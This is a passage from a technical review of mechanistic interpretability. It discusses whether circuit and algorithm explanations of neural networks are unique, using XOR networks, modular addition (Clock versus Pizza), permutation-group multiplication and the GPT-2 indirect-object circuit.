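An interchange intervention can set the OR neuron to 0 while the AND neuron is 1, a combination that no input produces, by running the network on (1, 1) and giving the OR neuron its value from (0, 0). If the output neuron is read as "OR and not AND", the predicted output is now 0, while reading it as the XOR of the two neurons predicts 1. A reading can therefore be consistent on all four inputs and still fail an intervention, so a count of consistent readings may include some that a further experiment would eliminate.

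Other differences are only a matter of labelling. Reading a neuron's high activation as "false" turns an AND gate into a NAND gate without changing the procedure, much like storing one of Network 1's values inverted. Each hidden neuron that we can relabel this way doubles the number of readings, so the raw totals are a poor measure of how many serious rivals there are. Counting those requires a rule for when two interpretations are the same. Sun and Toneva propose one, with necessary and sufficient conditions based on how similar the models' representations are.

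### Which claims are in trouble

The 85 circuits undermine any claim to have found *the* circuit for XOR, but weaker claims about components can still hold. If a neuron belongs to every perfect circuit, removing it must break the behaviour, because otherwise the network without that neuron would itself be a perfect circuit. The network therefore needs every part that all the circuits share, at least under the kind of ablation used in the search. A neuron missing from some of the circuits may matter too, because removing it could disrupt the rest of the network even though some smaller circuit works without it.

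When one circuit has several interpretations, its components are the same in all of them, but what each neuron does differs. The differences therefore cast doubt on claims about the neurons' functions, and on any claim about the algorithm that is built from those claims.

The second XOR network is a more direct problem for algorithm claims because four formulas fitted it. A researcher who had thought of only one would have found an IIA of 1 and might not have looked for the others.

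Finally, one algorithm may fit the network in several places. This undermines claims about where the network holds an intermediate value, which are the component claims inside an algorithm claim. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that the network follows the algorithm *somewhere*.

### Wider networks and real ones

The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from 2 neurons to 5, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. The count fell when they trained a network on several gates at once, presumably because learning more gates leaves less spare capacity.

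*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up with small networks and Boolean tasks, also found many more equivalent circuits in wider layers. Simpler tasks again had more redundancy. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so training sparser networks probably isn't enough to eliminate non-uniqueness.

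It is hard to extrapolate from this to language models. They are far wider than these XOR networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but they use the same weights for many tasks, which might reduce it. We can't determine from experiments on logic gates which effect is larger.

Méloux and colleagues searched only the last layers of a handwritten-digit classifier and found 3,209 valid circuits. All their counts are lower bounds.

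Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that models as simple as these XOR networks don't directly characterise circuits in transformers. However, their own experiments on GPT-2 produced two circuits that had perfect accuracy on the same task but shared only 4.1% of their connections.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applies exhaustive search to pretrained language models by limiting it to a small group of neurons. The models, which have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, answer questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model favour Simba, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

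A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, where each case is one question put to one model. The smallest subset that also changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. A weak preference is easier to overturn, so some of the apparent redundancy comes from the model already being close to the other answer.

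The study is small, and Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results. It also identifies only subsets of components, without giving a procedure for any of them. Still, its results make it hard to dismiss non-unique component claims as a quirk of XOR networks.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. On this view, having 85 circuits is not a problem, because different explanations can serve the same purpose.

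An engineer who wants to extract a small working copy of the XOR function can use any perfect circuit, but one who wants to disable a behaviour by removing a circuit needs to know whether another circuit could still produce it. The choice of explanation can also matter for prediction. "OR and not AND" and XOR give the same predictions for every ordinary input but different predictions for the swap. Anyone who cares about the result of such an experiment needs to know which explanation is right.

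*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the non-uniqueness result of Méloux and colleagues and examines its consequences for another use of explanations, a company filing one with a regulator. It varies seven choices that an analyst has to make and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. If so, a regulator has reason to ask how the company chose the circuit it filed, even if all the candidates passed the same test.

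Another reply is to make the test stricter. An IIA of 1 covers only swaps at the neurons in the alignment map and leaves the rest of the network unexplained. A stricter form of causal abstraction would require the map to account for every neuron, either as part of one of the algorithm's values or as irrelevant.

The stricter rule would eliminate some harmless duplicates. Suppose a network computes $a$ OR $b$ in one layer and the next layer copies it unchanged. Swapping the value in either layer has the same effect on the output, so there are two perfect minimal mappings, but they hardly conflict because the value is in both places. The stricter rule would combine them into one map that covers both neurons.

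The rule that an explanation must account for every neuron would be much harder to satisfy in a language model, where the researcher would have to deal with the neurons that serve other tasks. It also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because two different algorithms might each account for every neuron, especially if the alignment map can be very flexible. The rule seems most useful for catching explanations that work only because they ignore half of the network.

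### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Keeping only the smallest circuit would also shorten the list. This is easy in an XOR network, because the computer has already checked all the candidates. A language model has too many possible prompts to try them all, so a researcher has to estimate how often each set of components works. *The price of knowing how a network computes* calculates what that estimate requires.

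Let $S$ be a set of attention heads, and let $\mu_S$ be the share of interchange interventions on $S$ that give the model the source input's answer. For a threshold $\tau$, such as 90%, the size of the circuit is

$$M_\tau = \min\{\, |S| : \mu_S > \tau \,\}$$

The statement "some circuit of at most $k$ heads suffices", or $M_\tau \le k$, needs only one witness, however the researcher found it. If that set works on new prompts at a rate of $\tau + \Delta$ and the researcher accepts a probability $\alpha$ of asserting a false claim, the average number of interventions has to be at least

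$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_S, \tau)} \approx \frac{2\tau(1-\tau)\log(1/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(x, y) = x \log\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

The quantity $\mathrm{kl}(\mu_S, \tau)$ measures how much evidence each trial gives, on average, that the success rate is above the threshold. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the two means the claim needs about four times as many interventions. With a threshold of 90% and an $\alpha$ of 5%, a set that works 95% of the time needs at least about 180 interventions, while one that works 90.5% of the time needs about 21,000.

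For the statement "no smaller circuit suffices", the cost is the sum of the costs of excluding each smaller set:

$$\sum_{|S| < k} \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_S, \tau)}$$

Most of the terms are small. A set of heads that never succeeds is far below the threshold, and at 90% two failures are enough to exclude it. However, the large number of sets is a problem.

The researchers tested both kinds of statement on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Showing that some circuit of a given size suffices took between 32 and 45,329 interventions. At the 90% threshold, excluding each head in a model individually took 672 to 2,560 interventions. Excluding every pair took about 110,000 to 330,000, or close to two interventions per pair. At the same rate, excluding every set of three heads in a model with 576 heads would take about 63 million.

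Three claims that a circuit of a given size suffices remained unresolved after 200,000 interventions each. All three used a threshold of 98%, and the most-tested sets worked between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. These sets may well have met the threshold, but their success rates were too close to it to confirm this.

Sometimes the smallest set is unique. The same researchers studied five models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small that differ only in their random training seed. The task was to continue a sentence with the correct one of two names. In each model, no single head reached the 90% threshold, but exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads did.

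So a component claim can be identifiable in a language model once the researcher has fixed the size, the threshold and the kind of intervention. These interventions replaced the heads' outputs only at the last word of the prompt. They identify a pair of heads that can change the model's answer from that position, but not what those heads compute or how the model determined which name to give.

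## Modular addition and group multiplication: the strongest algorithm claims and their rivals

Some of the most detailed algorithm claims about trained networks come from work on modular arithmetic. Networks trained on this task have hundreds of neurons, far too many to list every circuit as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR. But the task has so few possible inputs that a computer can run the network on all of them.

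Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 this way. Their main network has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

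### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network adds by rotating around a circle in a four-step procedure, much as an hour hand goes from 10 to 1 in three hours. The angle of the number $a$ is $\theta_a = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$, called the *frequency*, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.

1. Convert $a$ and $b$ into points on the circle, $(\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a)$ and $(\cos\theta_b, \sin\theta_b)$.
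2. Combine them into the point for the sum:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

3. Score each possible answer $c$ by how close its point is to the point for the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

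The network doesn't need to compute a remainder, because a full turn returns the angle to its starting point. The score in step 3 is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer.

For example, suppose the modulus is 7, the frequency is 1, and the numbers to add are 3 and 6. The number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 is at (0.62, −0.78). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the point for 2. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

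With a modulus of 113, the points are much closer together, so the best wrong answer on any one circle scores 0.998. The network therefore needs step 4. Its main frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a wrong answer that is nearly right on one of these circles is usually far off on another. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6.

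### The evidence for the Fourier procedure

Nanda and colleagues tested the steps separately. Many of their tests use the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The table lists the main results and the kind of claim each supports. Loss is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct answers, and the full network's loss is 0.00000024.

| Test | Result | What it supports |
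|---|---|---|
| Split the input embeddings into frequencies | Only six of 56 frequencies are sizeable, and later parts of the network use five of them | A hint about what the network encodes, without an intervention |
| Compare the ten directions that the output weights read from the neurons with the sines and cosines of step 2 | The match explains 93% to 98% of the variance in each direction | A representational claim |
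| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with a formula in sines and cosines of one frequency | Loss rises by 3% and accuracy stays the same | Function claims about those neurons |
| Keep only the ten directions, or remove only those | Loss falls by half, or rises to 5.27, which is worse than guessing | A component claim, with directions as the components |
| Remove one frequency at a time from the logits | Loss rises sharply for the five main frequencies and does not rise for the rest | Necessity, with the other frequencies as controls |
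| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the scores in step 3 | The sum explains 95% of the variance, and loss falls | The last steps of the algorithm claim |

This is much better evidence than a list of important heads. Anyone could program the four steps, and the tests compare the network with the procedure at several points along the way. Replacing neurons with a formula serves a similar purpose to interchange interventions, which the tests don't include. The replacement resembles the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues that substitute part of a program for part of a network.

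The component claim is unusual because it is mostly about frequencies and directions, each spread over many neurons. Nanda and colleagues also report that two of the four attention heads approximately compute products of sines and cosines, and that the other two make the input embeddings larger.

The procedure also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five main frequencies, and again without them. The procedure began to form after about 1,400 passes through the training data, long before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came as the network lost what it had memorised.

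Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives the Fourier procedure its highest rating, "Validated (within scope)", and comments, "Every weight matrix explained." The comment overstates what has been explained. A matrix can do each of steps 1 and 3, but step 2 requires multiplying numbers together, which a layer of ReLU neurons cannot do directly because they add up their inputs and set negative totals to zero. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, which shows that the products are there but not how the neurons compute them.

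### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network may lead it to learn a different step 2. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Model B was a standard transformer. Model A had constant attention, so it always gave both numbers the same weight. Both models placed the numbers on circles.

Zhong and colleagues call the procedure of Nanda and colleagues the *Clock*, and attribute it to Model B. They argue that Model A uses another procedure, the *Pizza*, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies inside the circle, at

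$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All the pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. To get from the average to a score, the network has to double the angle and ignore the sign in front, and it can do both approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. An absolute value is easy for ReLU neurons to produce, unlike a product. The scores come out as

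$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor lowers the Pizza's score for the correct answer when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. With a modulus of 7, 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 both give 2. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.22 for 3 + 6. Two opposite points on the circle average to the centre, which is on every line, so their average doesn't determine their sum.

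Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the models apart. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, averaged over all differences, divided by the spread among all pairs:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \mathrm{std}(Q_{a,b,a+b} : a-b=d)}{\mathrm{std}(Q_{a,b,a+b} : \text{all } a, b)}$$

A low value means the logit depends mostly on how far apart the numbers are, as expected under the Pizza algorithm. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

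*Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between the output's gradients with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The Pizza starts by adding the embeddings, so the same small change to either has the same effect on the output. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

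Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle of Model A's embeddings at a time and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with its main circle alone and 91.4% with three circles, whereas Model B answered every pair correctly with three. Both models depend on several frequencies, so a list of the frequencies that matter could not distinguish them.

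Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between the two extremes by mixing learned attention with constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to be Pizzas, those with mostly learned attention tended to be Clocks, and the switch was fairly sharp. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share of learned attention.

These results describe a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper left most of the analysis of these for later work.

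The two measures are also indirect. They describe the logits and gradients, not the steps in between, and Zhong and colleagues say they treat the output pattern as the defining feature of a Pizza. For the angle-doubling step they ran the MLP layer on all inputs and checked that its output had the right form. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the layer as a black box, and explains how the neurons do the doubling. Each neuron has its own offset $\phi$. It receives $\cos(w_k a+\phi)+\cos(w_k b+\phi)$, sets negative values to zero, and adds the result to the score for $c$ with a weight of $\cos(w_k c+2\phi)$. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral, which Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, work out:

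$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(w_k a+\phi)+\cos(w_k b+\phi)\big]\,d\phi \ \propto\ \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the Pizza algorithm's score. The layer doubles the angle, but no single neuron does, so a function claim about one neuron would not reveal the doubling.

### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined what neurons receive before the ReLU. They model the input to each first-layer neuron as a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$:

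$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_R)$$

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if the two offsets are equal across a group of neurons with the same frequency, the group's inputs form the Pizza's disc. If the offsets are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the circle of a Clock. They also downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In each network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group they examined, and the points formed a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the offsets in the two kinds of transformer had nearly the same distribution. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

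This is good evidence against a Clock in which attention does all the multiplying and passes a finished sum to the neurons. It doesn't overturn the results of Nanda and colleagues, who found the sine and cosine of the sum in the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. The ReLU can turn a sum of waves into products, just as squaring $x + y$ produces $2xy$. Their network's outputs also don't look like a pure Pizza's. If the Pizza's extra factor were fully present, a formula without it could explain at most about 81% of the variance in the logits, but theirs explained 95%. A shared disc also doesn't explain why Model A and Model B had such different gradients. Perhaps these networks start like a Pizza and end more like a Clock, with learned attention accounting for some of the difference.

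In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that networks may compute their features with different circuits, but argue that all the circuits carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

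A neuron can detect a remainder if its frequency divides the modulus. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, the wave has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. These numbers form a *coset*. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the wave no longer repeats exactly, but it still peaks at 11 roughly evenly spaced places. A neuron with this frequency is active for the numbers near the peaks, which McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they leave one candidate.

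The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If $m$ frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus of $n$, then with probability at least $\rho$ the correct answer beats all the others by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For an even chance of winning by a quarter of $m$, this gives 7 frequencies for a modulus of 113 and only 10 for one ten times larger. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow with the logarithm of the modulus. One-layer networks without trainable embeddings were an exception and used every available frequency, but they don't know why trainable embeddings make the difference. Across a wide range of networks, McCracken and colleagues could also replace the neurons with simple waves, or sums of waves in deeper layers, without losing accuracy.

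Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store the waiting items differently. If an algorithm claim must state the intermediate values, Clock and Pizza are different, because after step 2 the Clock keeps only the sum while the Pizza also keeps a trace of the difference. The abstract algorithm covers both and is enough to predict the number of frequencies correctly, but not to predict that 3 + 6 gets a lower score than 1 + 1.

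Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual test, would miss this difference because it only compares answers. Suppose we run a modulus-7 network on 3 + 6 and overwrite the result of step 2 with its value from 1 + 1. The answer would still be 2 under both procedures, but the logit for 2 would rise from 0.22 to 1 only under the Pizza. To detect the difference, a researcher has to compare logits as well.

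The same procedure can also look different depending on how a researcher orders the numbers. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an artefact of using the Fourier transform for addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every nonzero number is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found only a few frequencies, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents on a circle, as in the algorithm for addition.

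The procedure also appears outside transformers trained on number pairs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. Some researchers argue that large language models add using a related procedure, which represents numbers as points on a helix.

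### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They add that this only works at a chosen level of abstraction, because defining equivalence without one leads to absurd results.

Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so their method, *Congruity*, makes variants of the two networks it is comparing. It changes components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the procedure intact. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal representations into another's. In each round, the method asks whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If $s$ is the number of times the answer is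 yes over $n$ rounds, with two comparisons per round, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If two networks have different interpretations, each should always be closer to its own variants, so $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If they share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variants only about half the time, which gives a score near 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01, so the score may also indicate how similar two procedures are.

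They also compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a sentence-completion task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These results are encouraging, but in this comparison the method requires knowing which components are outside the circuit. If the component claim is wrong, some of the variants may not carry out the original procedure. A high score also doesn't identify the shared procedure, so someone still has to interpret one of the networks.

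### Two explanations for multiplying permutations

Modular addition is one case of group multiplication. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each one. Another case is multiplication in $S_5$, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to multiply the elements of several groups, including $S_5$. They propose that the networks use *representations*, which assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

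$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the group element that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$ is the identity when $c$ is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier procedure is a special case.

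Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits of their main $S_5$ network, and that removing the rest of the logits left the loss unchanged. Which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied with the random seed. The researchers therefore conclude that interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others, even if they all follow the same general algorithm.

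Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) explained the same kind of network differently, using cosets. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, each neuron tests whether the product belongs to a particular coset, a set such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3. The neuron's input is roughly zero if the product is in the set. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and favour the answers outside the set. Enough neurons with different sets can eliminate every wrong answer.

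Stander and colleagues ran interventions, and the results fitted their explanation. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the numbers can't be divided into the cosets that the explanation needs, so these networks can't be using the algorithm it describes.

| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition with modulus 53 |
|---|---|---|
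| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are nearly the same, so they can't be strong evidence for cosets. The interventions changed the networks in ways that would affect many procedures alike. In a better test, the coset and representation explanations would have predicted different outcomes.

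*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with this dispute to argue for auditing, and describes the two conclusions as contradictory. The algorithms the two teams proposed do contradict each other, but both teams described the neurons' weights correctly. Wu and colleagues found that the weights have both properties, which together imply a more specific structure. For each representation, the network learns a small set of vectors that the group's elements permute. In the most common case for $S_5$, there are five vectors, one for each object, and the network needs at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors.

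This structure explains how ReLU neurons can find the product without multiplying matrices. Let $x$ and $y$ be the inputs and $z$ a candidate answer, and let $\sigma = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which leaves every object in place only if $z$ is correct. The network in effect assigns a number $a_i$ to each object, and up to scale the score of $z$ is

$$\text{constant} - \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_i - a_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

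The score of $z$ drops for each object that $\sigma$ moves to a place with a lower number. Suppose the numbers are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and $\sigma$ swaps the first two objects. Moving the first object lowers the score by 1, and moving the second doesn't change it. No objects move for the correct answer, so its score doesn't drop and $z$ finishes 1 point behind.

The explanation also accounts for a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Networks learn one representation of $S_5$ far more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the more common representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

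### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to try to prove how accurate the networks are. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Running every input through a small network is enough to prove its accuracy, but requires no understanding of how the network works. A correct explanation should provide a shortcut, and a better one should give a faster proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

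For a network trained on $S_5$, the proof goes as follows.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, meaning how far the correct answer's logit is above the best wrong one. In the explanation of Wu and colleagues the margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. Use the difference between the two networks' weights to calculate the most that their logits could differ on each input.
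4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

If $\tilde f$ is the idealised network and $f$ the real one, the network is certain to be right on $x$ and $y$ when

$$\tilde f(xy) - \max_{z \ne xy} \tilde f(z) \;>\; \max_{z \ne xy}\big|\tilde f(z) - f(z)\big| + \tilde f(xy) - f(xy)$$

Suppose the idealised network's correct answer leads by 10 points. If the real network's wrong answers are at most 3 points higher and its correct answer is at most 2 points lower, the correct answer still leads by at least 5. A false explanation can't produce a guarantee that is too high, because step 3 would then give a large difference between the idealised network and the real one.

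Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Running each network on all 14,400 inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The proofs based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for roughly half. The proofs based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't give separate figures for the explanation of Chughtai and colleagues, which leaves the ReLU step unspecified. They do say that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

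A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence, because it covers every input and depends on the explanation fitting the network's weights. Tests of Palumbo and colleagues' axioms use only a sample of inputs. A guarantee of 0% is harder to interpret, because the explanation could be wrong or incomplete, or the bound in step 3 could be too loose. Wu and colleagues accept that cosets describe something real about these networks, and that they may have been too pessimistic when turning the idea into a proof.

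Neither outcome identifies a unique algorithm, because another explanation might give an equally good proof. The method is also far from working on language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that small unexplained errors build up from one part of a network to the next, which weakens the guarantee even for a one-layer transformer.

The failed proofs were still useful. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 of them did not match the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all neurons in a circuit varied, and others lacked some of the required pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the weight patterns that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had described, so checking for those patterns would not have revealed the problem.

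## Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small: both claims about one model and task

The networks that add numbers or multiply permutations each learned a single task. GPT-2 Small learned to predict ordinary text, and choosing the right name at the end of a sentence is a tiny part of what it can do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) makes a component claim and an algorithm claim about how the model chooses that name. Other researchers have retested this work many times, so we can compare how the two claims have held up for the same model and task.

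### The task and the 26 heads

In indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The names come in either ABBA order, as in the example (Mary, John, John, then Mary), or BABA order, with the first two names swapped.

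The main measure is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. At that value, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The measure doesn't include the other words the model could predict, and the right name's average probability was only 49%.

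Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 Small implements this procedure:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They attribute it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
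| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal, using the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
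| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

Mechanistic Validity uses this task as its example of a component claim, but three of the ten heads it lists (5.1, 7.10 and 8.11) are not among the 26. It also cites results from zero ablation, although Wang and colleagues found that method noisy and used mean ablation instead.

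"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". These averages keep information about grammar but not about which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%.

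These experiments left the MLP layers intact. Ablating all the MLP layers except the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore explain how information moves between words, but they depend on MLP layers that the study does not explain.

### What each experiment supports

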